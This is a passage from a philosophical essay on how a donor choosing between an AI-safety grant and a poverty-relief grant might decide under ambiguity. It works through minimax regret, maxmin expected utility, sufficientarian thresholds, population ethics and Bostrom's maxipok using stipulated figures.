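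The fourth row reverses the result. The largest regrets are now 8 billion for the AI grant and 2,000 fewer for the poverty grant, so the poverty grant has the smaller regret by 2,000 lives. The donor has only admitted that this state could happen, without learning anything about its probability. The change would be modest under expected utility. If the AI grant were a tenth as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one, its value at the stipulated 10 percent risk would fall from 8,000 lives to 7,200.

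Regret also depends on which options are available, including those nobody takes. For example, a third grant, for medical AI in poor countries, could be added to the earlier stipulated estimates, which assume no backfiring. This grant would save 15,500 people if the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent but only 1,000 if the risk is 20 percent.

| Grant | Lives saved, 1% risk | Lives saved, 20% risk | Largest regret with two grants | Largest regret with three |
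|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 800 | 16,000 | 1,200 | 14,700 |
| Poverty | 2,000 | 2,000 | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Medical AI | 15,500 | 1,000 | Not available | 15,000 |

The donor rejects the new grant, but its presence makes them switch from AI safety to poverty. This happens because regret measures each option against the best one available, and if the risk is 1 percent, the new grant is the best. If its organizers withdrew the application, the donor would switch back. Maxmin expected utility doesn't have this problem, since each option's lowest value stays the same whatever other options are available.

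A defender could say that missed opportunities matter, so a new opportunity should change how we judge the others. That may be sensible for someone who has to answer to a board afterwards, but it is harder to accept from a donor who cares only about saving lives, because the medical grant's existence doesn't change what the other two would achieve. The best protection is to fix the lists of states and options before calculating regrets, much as climate researchers test policies against a standard set of scenarios.

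### Known programs and split donations

Buchak has also studied what ambiguity aversion means for the choice between health programs and efforts to reduce existential risk, and for whether to give to more than one charity. Buchak discusses both questions in a lecture that the Global Priorities Institute (2019) hosted in Oxford, and in later work based on it.

Buchak compares three programs with the same expected value. A steady program adds about 1 unit of good for certain. An insurance program makes a disaster worth −100 one percentage point less likely. A lottery program makes a triumph worth +100, such as settling other planets, one percentage point more likely. A donor who is averse to risk about how the world goes ranks insurance first, then the steady program, then the lottery. A donor who likes risk ranks them in reverse.

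Ambiguity aversion can lead a donor to prefer the steady program to both the insurance and lottery programs. Suppose nobody knows whether those two programs would change the probability by one percentage point, by two or not at all. Each is then worth between 0 and 2 units. A donor who gives three quarters of the weight to the lowest value and the rest to the highest values each program at 0.5 units, so they prefer the steady program, which is worth 1. If the donor is averse to both risk and ambiguity, the steady program beats the lottery, but whether it beats the insurance depends on which aversion is stronger.

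This explains why some donors prefer proven programs better than "risk aversion" does, since it doesn't require them to care about their own role. But it assumes, as Buchak says, that the programs have equal expected value and that the ambiguity is about what a program would achieve. In the worked case, the AI grant has four times the expected value of the poverty grant at the stipulated 10 percent risk. The ambiguity there is about the background risk, which is why maxmin expected utility could favor the AI grant.

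Buchak discusses splitting donations using the example of a donor with $200 and two charities. Each $100 does 1 unit of good if the charity's approach fails and 2 if it succeeds. If each approach has somewhere between a 25 and a 75 percent chance of success, giving everything to either charity has an expected value of between 2.5 and 3.5 units.

Whether it helps to split the money depends on how the two unknown chances are related. If the charities rely on rival theories of the same disease, so that one has a 75 percent chance exactly when the other has 25, then giving each $100 is worth 3 units under every estimate, and an ambiguity-averse donor will split. If both chances could be 25 percent at once, splitting is still worth between 2.5 and 3.5 units, so it removes no ambiguity and the donor has no reason to do it. An expected utility maximizer never has to split in an example like this,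 where each dollar does as much good as the last.

If other people have already given a lot of money to support one theory, an ambiguity-averse donor who cares about the overall result should give everything to the other. Suppose two donors can each save 10 people for certain, or back one of two rival treatments that would save 22 if its theory is right. Each theory has a 40 to 60 percent chance of being right, and exactly one is right. If each donor considers only their own gift, maxmin expected utility values either treatment at 8.8 lives (40 percent of 22), so both choose the certain option and together save 20 people. If each had backed a different treatment, they would have saved 22 for certain.

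In the worked case, maxmin expected utility gives no reason to split the money. The poverty grant makes the same difference under every estimate, and moving money to AI safety only lowers the minimum. But minimax regret recommends splitting if smaller grants have proportionally smaller effects. On the stipulated estimates, putting about 92 percent of the $10 million into AI safety and 8 percent into poverty relief gives the smallest maximum regret, about 1,105 deaths. If the AI money could also raise the risk by as much as it could lower it, the share for AI safety falls to 44 percent. Allowing for that harm therefore moves about half of the money to poverty relief, whereas a donor who had to choose a single grant would move all of it.

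### An experiment with real charities

Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes (2022), in *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving*, tested whether attitudes to risk and ambiguity explain which kind of charity people choose. They recruited 1,506 people, chosen to represent the United Kingdom, and analyzed 1,245 after removing those who failed more than one comprehension or attention check. Participants earned 75 pence for filling in questionnaires and could donate some or all of it.

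Each participant saw two real charities, one drawn at random from each of two groups. The "sure-thing" group provided deworming drugs, cash transfers or malaria nets. The "probabilistic" group worked on pandemics, nuclear war or AI risk. 35.8 percent of participants gave anything, and 84.7 percent of the givers chose the sure-thing charity.

The researchers measured ambiguity aversion with a version of Ellsberg's test, which asked people to price a bet on an urn with five red and five black balls and a bet on an urn with an unknown mix. To measure risk aversion, they let participants open as many as 25 boxes that paid 2 pence each, knowing that one contained a bomb that would wipe out their winnings. About 84 percent were averse to risk, but only 34 percent to ambiguity. Neither attitude predicted which charity people chose, and further tests suggested that any effect was negligible.

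When participants later saw only one charity, 36.3 percent gave to a sure-thing charity and 22.8 percent to a probabilistic one. Attitudes to risk and ambiguity again made no clear difference. Participants classified as purely altruistic from their accounts of past giving were relatively more willing to support the probabilistic charities.

Ambiguity aversion seems a poor explanation for this sample's preference for proven charities, since only a third of participants were averse to ambiguity but 85 percent of givers chose a proven charity. Beliefs about impact were a much better guide, as people who gave to a probabilistic charity also tended to rate it as more effective. However, the researchers asked about impact after people had chosen, so people may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choice.

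The experiment is a limited test of how people would make larger gifts. Someone who doesn't mind an urn with unknown odds when a few pence are at stake might still be uneasy about staking $10 million on a guess. The charities also differ in ways unrelated to the odds, since a child under a bed net is easier to picture than a safer AI system. And because the experiment only records what people do, it doesn't settle what they should do.

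### Refusing free information

The most serious objections to ambiguity aversion concern decisions with more than one step. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that Ellsberg's choices seem sensible only until people have to learn something and choose again. In the second pair of bets on the urn, for example, someone might offer to tell you for free, before you choose, whether the ball is yellow.

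1. Without the information, you bet on black or yellow, which has a two-in-three chance.
2. If you learn that the ball is yellow, you win either way.
3. If you learn that it isn't, the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. Maxmin expected utility now tells you to bet on red.
4. Accepting the information therefore means that you win on red or yellow, a bet whose lowest chance is only one in three.

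If you foresee this, you will refuse the information and even pay up to $33 to avoid it. Otherwise, you will make a plan and then abandon it halfway through.

Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that your aim is to commit yourself, not to avoid information, because you don't trust yourself to stick to the better bet. If you could hear the answer and bind yourself in advance to bet on black, you would lose nothing by listening. We don't call it absurd when people leave their credit cards at home for a similar reason.

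Siniscalchi also explains why some such drawback is unavoidable. Expected utility maximizers carry out their plans, and at each step they consider only what can still happen. Nobody can do both and still have every attitude to ambiguity that Ellsberg's examples allow. You could keep your plan and bet on black after learning that the ball isn't yellow, but your reason would be that black or yellow was a good bet when yellow was still possible. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to letting money you have already spent affect your next decision.

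Siniscalchi's reply shows that an ambiguity-averse person can be consistent, but it doesn't make the $33 easier to explain. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2022) suggests a compromise: prefer rules that permit people to avoid free evidence over rules that require them to avoid it. A permissive rule might, for example, allow any option that does best on at least one estimate. In the worked case it would allow both grants, since poverty does best at 1 percent and AI safety at 20 percent. The donor would not be required to avoid free evidence, but would have no recommendation about which grant to choose.

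Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that people make Ellsberg's choices by applying a sensible everyday habit where it doesn't fit. In everyday life, it is wise to refuse a bet with unknown odds because whoever offers it may have rigged them, but an honest experimenter hasn't rigged the urn. A donor's position may be closer to everyday life, because the people asking for the money often supply the estimates. The donor can still discount those estimates without any special rule for ambiguity.

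In the worked case, a free report on the true risk would do no harm under maxmin expected utility, but the rule gives the donor no reason to pay for one. Suppose a study costing $100,000, or 1 percent of the budget, would reveal the risk before the donor chose. If the donor measures the difference they make, the lowest value with the study is 1,980 deaths averted, because the study might only confirm that the risk is 1 percent. Without the study they are sure of 2,000, so they refuse it. A donor who measures how the world goes also refuses, since at a risk of 20 percent the money for the study could have averted 160 deaths, and the study wouldn't change the choice. Under minimax regret the donor buys the study, because it cuts the largest regret from 1,200 deaths to 160.

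## Setting a threshold of enough and counting who falls below it

A donor may care more about whether everyone has enough than about who has the least. Sufficientarianism is the view that everyone having enough matters most, or even that nothing else matters. Its supporters define "enough" as a threshold of welfare and give special importance to raising people to it.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt started the modern debate in 1987 by arguing that what matters morally is "that each should have enough", and that inequality isn't bad in itself. In one of his examples, ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, and only 40 units exist. If each got four units, all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight of them would save those eight.

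Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, reached a similar view by criticizing prioritarianism, which gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. Prioritarianism has no upper limit, so it gives a millionaire some priority over a billionaire when someone is handing out fine wine. Crisp thought an impartial spectator would feel compassion for the badly off, but not for millionaires. He set the threshold at the level where this compassion stops, and gave absolute priority to people below it.

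Philosophers usually split sufficientarianism into two claims, a division that *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* credits to Paula Casal. The positive thesis is that it is especially important to get people to the threshold, and the negative thesis is that inequalities above it don't matter. Sufficientarians disagree with Rawls over the negative thesis. If a country's worst-paid workers were comfortable dentists, the difference principle would still require the government to raise their incomes, but a sufficientarian would see no need to.

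### Counting people or measuring shortfalls

On the usual reading, Frankfurt wanted to maximize the number of people who have enough. Under this headcount rule, it doesn't matter how far anyone falls below the threshold. In a commentary on a book about health-care priorities, Zameska sets the threshold at 10 and compares two situations. In the first, two people are at −10. In the second, one person is at −100 and another is at −1,000. The headcount rule ranks the two equally because nobody has enough in either, though the total shortfall is 40 in the first and 1,120 in the second. The rule also ranks a situation with one person at 11 and any number of people in terrible misery above one with three people at 9.

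Counting heads can still be defended. *Haves and Have-Nots* (Chambers and Ye 2023) derives the rule from a few axioms without assuming a threshold. Everyone counts alike, and people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to it. The crucial axiom concerns a society where everyone starts out equal. If a change to Alice's situation makes society worse, no gain to Bob can make up for it, even in part. The paper proves that anyone who accepts all the axioms must divide situations into sufficient and insufficient and count the people in sufficient ones. But the axiom about Alice and Bob is very demanding. If both start at 5 and Alice's drop to 0 makes society worse, raising Bob to 7 doesn't improve society at all.

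Many sufficientarians therefore prefer to measure shortfalls, often giving deeper ones extra weight.

### Does extinction leave anyone below the line?

Whether extinction leaves anyone below the threshold depends on whether the threshold applies to how people are doing at a given moment or to their lives as a whole. Nobody is below a momentary threshold after extinction, because nobody exists, but the people who died in the catastrophe may fall below a whole-life threshold because their lives were cut short.

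Suppose the threshold applies to each moment. A child with malaria is below the line while ill, but the shortfall ends when the child dies. A sudden, painless AI catastrophe that killed everyone would create no shortfalls, and it would remove the 824 million people in extreme poverty from the count. Even a painful catastrophe would soon count as an improvement. If everyone spent a week dying in misery, the end of extreme poverty would offset those extra days lived below the line in about two months.

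On this reading, both grants in the worked case do harm. If the 2,000 children whom the poverty grant saves go on living on less than $3 a day, the grant adds 2,000 people to the number below the line. At the stipulated 10 percent risk, the AI grant raises by one in a million the chance that 824 million poor people stay alive, which adds 824 people to that number in expectation. A defender could rightly object that dying at two is a way of having too little, but accepting this means giving up the momentary reading.

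The threshold gives much more plausible answers when we apply it to whole lives. A child who dies at two has had far less than enough, and so has almost any young person killed by an AI, even if the death is painless.

The two readings also lead to different conclusions if humanity ends because people stop having children. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, and sufficientarians can object only to going extinct. If the last generation lives long and well, none of its members falls below the threshold on the whole-life reading. But the final members may grow old with no one to farm or nurse for them, so they could fall below it on the momentary reading.

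| Event | Threshold for each moment | Threshold for whole lives |
|---|---|---|
| A child dies of malaria at two | A shortfall during the illness only | One deep shortfall |
| AI kills everyone suddenly and painlessly | None | Billions |
| AI kills everyone through a year of famine | Billions for a year, then none | Billions |
| People gradually stop having children | Perhaps the last old people | None, if everyone lives long and well |
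| A permanent dictatorship keeps everyone in misery | Billions, for as long as it lasts | Billions |

Applying the threshold to whole lives also has an awkward implication. A healthy 60-year-old who has already had enough suffers no shortfall if an AI kills her. A sufficientarian can say that killing her is wrong because it violates her rights, but that reason doesn't come from the threshold.

### The two grants measured by whole lives

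Applying the whole-life threshold to the worked case requires some further assumptions. Suppose a person has had enough after 50 good years. Suppose also that 6 billion of the 8 billion people alive are under 50, with ages spread evenly from 0 to 50, and that all of them would reach 50 good years if no catastrophe came. The 2,000 children would die at two without the poverty grant and reach 50 with it.

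At a risk of 10 percent, the AI grant then prevents 6,000 expected shortfalls, one millionth of 6 billion. These shortfalls average 25 years, compared with 48 years for each child who dies at two. The last row squares each shortfall to give larger ones more weight.

| Measure | AI grant, 1% risk | AI grant, 10% risk | AI grant, 20% risk | Poverty grant | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
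| People brought to enough | 600 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 2,000 | 3.3% |
| Years of shortfall removed | 15,000 | 150,000 | 300,000 | 96,000 | 6.4% |
| Squared shortfalls removed | 500,000 | 5 million | 10 million | 4.6 million | 9.2% |

The AI grant still does better at the middle estimate on all three measures, but only just on the last. The more a donor cares about depth, the better the poverty grant looks, because malaria mostly kills small children and an AI catastrophe would kill people of every age. (The table ignores the chance that some of the rescued children would die young in the catastrophe anyway.)

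Poverty can reverse this pattern. If hardship halves the value of each year, a rescued child who lives to 60 has the equivalent of 30 good years and never reaches the threshold, so saving that child counts for nothing under the headcount rule. Measured by shortfall, the rescue still counts for 29 good years, because the child would otherwise have had the equivalent of only one. A donor who cares about the poor therefore has a strong reason to reject the headcount rule, even though charities often describe their work as "lifting people over the poverty line".

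These figures also assume that we look at what actually happens to people in each possible future. We could instead ask whether each person's expected number of good years is enough. A 30-year-old who would otherwise have 80 good years, but who faces a 10 percent chance of dying now, can expect 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75, which is far above the threshold of 50. Even a newborn can expect 72. By this test, a 10 percent chance of extinction leaves nobody below the threshold, so the 6 billion shortfalls are no longer counted. Most children at risk of malaria are also above the threshold, since few of them will die of it.

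*Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism* (Adler, Bossert and colleagues, 2025) develops the version based on actual results. This version ranks options by the total shortfall in each possible future, weighted by probability, and compares welfare above the line only to break ties. Even a small chance that someone falls short therefore outweighs any gain to people who have enough.

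This version better explains why catastrophes are bad, but it conflicts with expected utility when a choice involves people on both sides of the line. Adler and colleagues add that tiny changes in circumstances can cause large changes in policy. Ignoring welfare above the line avoids both problems, but then there is no reason to give people who already have enough a further benefit, even when it is free. This does not affect the choice between the two grants, because both reduce expected shortfalls.

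### Who draws the line?

Critics often object that any threshold is arbitrary. If the threshold is 50 good years, a person stops being counted as below it on the day they complete the fiftieth, though nothing special happens that day. Defenders usually reply that governments manage with poverty lines that are no less arbitrary. Adler and colleagues recommend using a fixed line and testing how much the results change when it is moved. With a line tied to median income, a country with a very high median might count as poorer than one with a very low median.

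In the worked case, with the same even spread of ages, a threshold of 20 good years leaves 2.4 billion people who could fall short in a catastrophe, and the break-even risk by headcount rises from 3.3 to 8.3 percent. With a threshold of five years, it is 33 percent, which is above the stipulated range. At a risk of 10 percent, the AI grant brings more people to the threshold only if the threshold is higher than about 17 years. A threshold low enough to cover only the most obvious deprivation therefore favours the poverty grant.

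So someone has to choose the threshold. Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, show that a group can choose it by vote without giving anyone a reason to misstate their opinion. Simple majority works if the number of voters is odd and each voter likes a proposal less the further it is from their favourite. At least for a foundation's board or a parliament, this improves on asking what an impartial spectator would say. But the voters may still choose badly, and future people have no vote on the threshold, even though it will determine whether their lives count as gains or losses.

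### Why the critical level can't be below the threshold

To judge futures of different sizes, a sufficientarian also needs a critical level, the welfare level at which adding a life makes a population neither better nor worse. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, give a rule with both numbers in it. For each person below the threshold, it takes

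*g*(*u*) − *d*,

where *u* is lifetime well-being, *g* is a function that gives deeper shortfalls extra weight, and *d* is a constant at least as large as any value *g* takes below the threshold. Every such term is negative. The population with the higher total is better, whatever the lives above the line are like. Only if the totals are equal does the rule turn to people at or above the threshold, adding up *g*(*u*) − *g*(*c*), where *c* is the critical level. The larger *d* is, the less depth matters, and the rule approaches Frankfurt's headcount.

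Bossert and colleagues prove that *c* can't be below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 and someone proposes a critical level of 6:

1. Take a group of people who are all below 10. Adding a person at 6 makes things neither better nor worse.
2. Adding a person at 8 must be better than adding one at 6, so it is better than adding nobody.
3. Now place each version of the group in a world that also contains well-off people. People below the line have absolute priority, so the world with the extra person at 8 is better, even if the other world has an extra person at 12.
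4. But those two worlds differ only in whether one person has 8 or 12. The rule has ranked the world where that person is worse off above the other.

If we keep absolute priority and a constant critical level, we can avoid this problem only by setting the critical level at 10 or higher. Adding a life below the threshold then always makes the world worse, even if the person is glad to be alive.

### One future life below the line

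Suppose a well-being of zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and the threshold of enough is 10. Everyone in the present generation has had enough. Humanity can either end painlessly with this generation or continue, in which case ten billion more people will have a well-being of 80 and one will have 9.

| | Further lives | Added shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity ends | None | 0 |
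| Humanity survives | Ten billion at 80, one at 9 | 1 |

Critical-level sufficientarianism ranks extinction after the present generation above survival if even one future life would fall below the threshold, including a life worth living. The ten billion excellent lives don't change this ranking, since they could only break a tie. Maximin led to a similar conclusion, but only if some future life would be worse than any so far.

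A violent end is harder to recommend, because on the earlier assumptions it would leave 6 billion people short of a full life. But if more than about one in 17,000 of the 10¹⁴ future people fell below the threshold, there would be more shortfalls among them than that. About one person in ten is extremely poor today. If 1 percent of future people fell short, then at the stipulated 10 percent risk the AI grant would prevent 6,000 shortfalls among people alive now and add a million among future people. The poverty grant would also add shortfalls, because if family sizes stayed fixed, the descendants of the 2,000 children would include more than 200,000 people below the threshold.

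Lowering the threshold helps only a little. With the line at 10, adding one person at −5, who is 15 short, counts as better than adding 20 people at 9, who are 20 short in total. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion, because it ranks adding a life not worth living above adding lives that are. Bossert and colleagues show that their rule avoids both this and Parfit's repugnant conclusion only if the threshold is exactly zero and the critical level is above it. "Enough" would then mean a life barely worth living, which is not what Frankfurt or any anti-poverty campaigner meant. One future life below zero would still make survival worse than an empty world.

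### Making the priority weaker

The trouble comes from giving absolute priority to people below the threshold. Critics also object that this priority implies that moving one person from 9 to 9.01 matters more than raising everyone else from 20 to 80. A follower of Crisp can reply by setting the threshold so high that nobody above it needs our compassion. Gains above it are then less urgent, but it's hard to believe that a hundredth of a point for one person outweighs all of them. Raising the threshold also puts more future lives below it, which strengthens the argument for an empty world.

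Rules that give absolute priority to *crossing* the threshold face an even worse case. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines millions of people whose lives are as bad as a concentration camp victim's. Such rules require us to give one person just below the threshold the tiny benefit that takes her to it, even if we could instead improve the millions of lives enormously, though not quite to the threshold.

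Zameska defends absolute priority with an example from Yitzhak Benbaji. A disease will kill 100,000 young people within two days, and we can either cure one of them or give them all one very pleasant day. If enough small pleasures can outweigh a life, we should choose the pleasant day, which Zameska finds at least as hard to accept as Arneson's case. The comparison is fair, and Zameska admits that both results are deeply counterintuitive. Zameska chooses absolute priority over the alternative because of population ethics. It implies that adding people below the line always makes things worse, which blocks the repugnant conclusion. But the same implication leads to the preference for an empty world, so it's a poor reason to accept Arneson's case.

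The natural repair is to make the priority large but finite. Suppose the critical level is 20, so that each life at 80 adds 60, and each point of shortfall below the threshold counts *w* times as much as a point above the critical level. In the example of ten billion people and one unfortunate, *w* would have to exceed 600 billion for the empty world to rank higher. If 1 percent of future people had 9 and the rest had 80, a *w* of about 5,900 would be enough. Benbaji's *Sufficiency or Priority?* describes a gentler version, in which the extra weight shrinks steadily to nothing as people approach the threshold, so the shortfall of a life at 9 would get almost no extra weight.

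A donor who weakens the priority has to accept the result in the pleasant day example and choose a critical level without absolute priority as a guide. Thornley, in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, compares one person at welfare level 5 with three people at level 2. If the critical level, which is subtracted from each person's welfare, is 0, the three are better, by 6 to 5, but if it is 4, the one is better, by 1 to −6. A low critical level leads to the repugnant conclusion, while a high one counts many lives worth living as losses, which leads to the sadistic conclusion.

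*How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) shows that if critical levels exist, any continuous, efficient and equitable ranking of populations implies a version of either the repugnant or the sadistic conclusion. Leximin avoids both, but it isn't continuous, and it brings back absolute priority in its strictest form.

### Several thresholds, or no ranking at all

Other sufficientarians add thresholds instead. A low one might mark basic needs and a higher one a flourishing life. *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism* (2022) allows for this by giving benefits in lower ranges of welfare priority over benefits in higher ones. Someone who has escaped poverty but has little else would then still have a claim to help. However, sufficientarians would have more thresholds to defend. And if the lowest threshold keeps its absolute priority, one future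 life below it still outweighs everything above it, so the argument for an empty world still applies, only with a slightly worse life as its example.

We could also refuse to rank some populations. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *Population ethics with thresholds*, drop the absolute priority and require one population to beat another of a different size by a set margin before it counts as better. (The "thresholds" in their title are these margins, not lines of enough.) Suppose the critical level is 20 and the margin is 20 points for each extra person. Ten billion future lives at 80 exceed the critical level by 600 billion points in total, which is more than the required 200 billion, so survival is better than an empty world. If those lives averaged 35, the total excess would be 150 billion, and survival would be neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as an empty world.

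This fits the feeling that some questions about who should exist have no answer, but it leaves a donor without guidance in those cases. Thornley also objects that, on views of this type, adding lives with nothing good or bad in them can cancel real improvements. With the same numbers, suppose everyone alive gains one point, but a billion extra people also come into existence and spend their lives in a dreamless coma. On these views, the result is no longer better than before, although 8 billion people have gained and nobody has suffered.

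None of these repairs makes the absence of future people a shortfall, since a person who never exists can't have too little. Kyllönen's *Towards A Multispecies Population Ethics* proposes two kinds of threshold, one for the flourishing of individual organisms and another for whole populations. With a threshold for populations, extinction could count as a shortfall even if every individual had enough. A defender of that idea has to explain why a population should matter apart from the people or animals in it.

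## Treating the survival of civilization as the threshold

A donor could set a threshold for humanity as a whole, rather than for each person, and consider only whether we end up above it. Bostrom's maxipok principle works this way. After rejecting maximin, he proposed that people who want to do good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called maxipok at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion".

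Suppose one policy has a 5 percent chance of ending in extinction and otherwise leads to a future worth 60. A second has a 6 percent chance of extinction and otherwise leads to a future worth 100. Maximin ranks them equally because extinction is the worst result of both. The second policy has the higher expected utility, 94 to 57. Maxipok ranks the first higher because it has a better chance of avoiding extinction and a future worth 60 presumably meets the threshold.

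Maxipok treats all OK outcomes as equally good and all existential catastrophes as equally bad. It therefore gives no reason to prefer a quiet extinction to a galaxy full of torment, or the reverse, because both are existential catastrophes. Expected utility theory would rank actions the same way if we gave every OK outcome a value of 1 and every other outcome a value of 0.

Maxipok is stricter than satisficing because its follower has to maximize the chance of an OK outcome. If one option gives humanity a 98 percent chance and another gives 99, the follower has to take the second. A satisficer, as the economist Herbert Simon used the word, decides what would be good enough, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that qualifies, like someone who sells a house to the first buyer to offer $300,000. The philosopher Michael Slote went further and thought a seller may take a good enough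 price even when a higher one is available for no extra effort. Maxipok rules out both approaches when the choice affects the probability of an OK outcome.

### Robust satisficing

Robust satisficing resembles maxipok more closely. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes it as deciding what outcome would be good enough, then looking for the option that produces such an outcome in the widest range of circumstances. Analysts at the research institute RAND use it for long-term policy when they don't trust any single set of probabilities. In one study they compared a carbon tax, subsidies for efficient technology and a mixture of the two across 1,611 possible futures, each based on a different combination of assumptions.

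Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, compare the method to an election in which each probability estimate votes for every option that is satisfactory on that estimate. This avoids vote splitting between similar options. Suppose instead that each estimate votes only for its favorite, with 60 percent voting for the mixed policy and 40 percent for the tax. If a second, very similar mixed policy is added, the 60 percent may split evenly between the two, and the tax wins. The tax would lose if the estimates that voted for one mixed policy could also vote for the other.

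In the worked case, the estimates of risk from 1 to 20 percent serve as the voters, and the result depends on what counts as satisfactory. If a grant must avert at least 2,000 expected deaths, the poverty grant wins because it passes on every estimate, while the AI grant passes only on estimates of 2.5 percent or higher. If the minimum is 3,000, the poverty grant never passes, and the AI grant wins because it passes on every estimate of 3.75 percent or higher.

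The donor could instead use Bostrom's threshold and count the states in which humanity avoids catastrophe under each grant. Of the three states used for outcome maximin, there are two such states under the AI grant and one under the poverty grant. Adding the state in which the AI grant causes a catastrophe makes the count two each. Dividing that state in two, according to which company builds the dangerous system, raises the poverty grant's count to three and leaves the AI grant's at two.

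Mogensen and Thorstad raise the underlying problem that saying an option passes in "more" of the possibilities requires a measure of them that looks very much like a probability distribution, and the method is meant for people who don't have one. They think a defender might avoid this problem when the voters are probability estimates, since none of the estimates has to be the correct one. The problem is harder to avoid when the voters are states, because exactly one state is real. Maxipok avoids it by using probabilities openly, but its user then has to find them.

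### Does poverty relief make catastrophe less likely?

Under maxipok, the AI grant's score is the risk it removes, which is 1 in a million at the stipulated risk of 10 percent. The poverty grant counts only for its effect on humanity's survival, because 2,000 deaths fall far short of an existential catastrophe. If the poverty grant has no such effect, the AI grant ranks higher at every level of risk, including 1 percent, where it averts fewer deaths than the poverty grant.

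For the two grants to tie at 10 percent, the poverty grant would itself have to lower the risk by 1 in a million. If that effect grew in proportion to lives saved, saving 200 million people from malaria would eliminate the danger from AI, which is hard to believe. A smaller effect is possible, and some people have argued for one.

Ghenis (2021), in *Mortality, existential risk, and universal basic income*, suggests that people who escape poverty become more patient and trusting, and so more willing to support the international cooperation needed against climate change, pandemics and unaligned AI. Each step is plausible, but Ghenis describes these mechanisms without measuring their effect on existential risk. Ghenis discloses running two nonprofits that work on basic income and similar policies.

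Economic growth might help by getting humanity through a time of perils sooner. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, find this argument inconclusive. If values improve over time and the danger of AI depends on the values of whoever is in power when it arrives, faster growth could make things worse by bringing AI sooner. They are more confident that better education and institutions would reduce existential risk, though they don't know by how much. This somewhat supports funding schools, but it supports funding bed nets much less.

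It is also suspicious when the same charity turns out to be best for two very different purposes. *Addressing global poverty as a strategy* gives the example of Oliver, who claims that donating to the opera is the best way both to support the arts and to improve human welfare. He probably believes this because he likes opera. A donor who already wanted to fund malaria nets, and then concludes that nets are also the best protection against AI, should have the same doubt. The poverty grant has no measured effect on the survival of civilization, and even the direction of any effect is uncertain, so its score under maxipok should be close to zero.

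### The world government example

Maxipok assumes that the donor can ignore differences among the futures that pass. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue that this can lead to bad choices even for someone who cares mainly about the far future. They compare each action with a baseline in which the person wastes the time or money. With the value of an existential catastrophe set at zero, the action's gain in expected value is

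(*P* − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P* × (*K* − *K*₀).

*P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if the person takes the action, and *K* is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. *P*₀ and *K*₀ are the same quantities for the baseline. The part before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe less likely. The part after it is the action's trajectory impact, which comes from making a surviving civilization better or worse.

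In their example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1 percent risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would eliminate the risk but permanently entrench authoritarian control, reducing the value of all future civilization by 5 percent. If civilization's future is worth 1 when it survives without that government, the existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05. Expected value falls from 0.99 to 0.95. Under Maxipok, the world government is still the better choice because it raises the chance of survival from 99 to 100 percent. *Against Maxipok*, a summary by Forethought, the research organization that published the paper, describes this as "saving the world in a way that makes it worse".

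The conclusion depends on the assumed figure of 5 percent. The world government would be worthwhile if it reduced the value of the future by less than 1 percent, or if the risk of extinction without it were above 5 percent.

The two grants can produce the same conflict. In Alexandrie and Eden's model with fixed family sizes, saving 2,000 of 8 billion people makes every later generation larger by one part in 4 million. If the value of the future is proportional to its population, then at a stipulated risk of 1 percent, the poverty grant has a trajectory impact of about 0.25 millionths of that value, and the AI grant has an existential impact of 0.1 millionths. The poverty grant has the higher expected value, but its lasting benefit counts as zero under maxipok. At a risk of 10 percent, the AI grant's impact rises to one millionth, and it is the better choice under both rules.

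Defenders of maxipok can reply that a rule of thumb isn't supposed to be right every time. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's version of *Against Maxipok* makes this point and adds that critics need to show that some other rule would usually do better. A second commenter points out that maxipok is easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values should shape it forever.

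MacAskill and Assadi propose working instead on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. These could include the rights of digital minds and the division of resources in space. This rule gives the right answer in the world government example, where the figures are given. In practice, a donor would have to judge which institutions will be better in a million years, and it is easier to be badly wrong about that than about whether extinction is bad.

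### Are futures either very good or nearly worthless?

If a surviving civilization always ended up almost as good as possible, trajectory impact would hardly matter. Bostrom thought that the more sharply likely futures divide into very good and very bad, the more useful it is to think in terms of existential risk. MacAskill and Assadi call the strong version of this idea Dichotomy, the view that nearly all the probability lies in a cluster of excellent futures and a cluster of nearly worthless ones, and that nothing we do can bring about a future in between. They consider three defenses of this view.

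One defense is that good societies converge, so that perhaps any civilization good enough to achieve 1 percent of what is possible will keep learning until it achieves 90 percent. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is right and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded by them. A defender could answer that very rich people run out of selfish things to buy and spend the rest on doing good. But some selfish wants, such as the wish to live as long as possible, may never run out, and people who do spend their fortunes trying to do good may be wrong about what is good and, for example, build endless temples.

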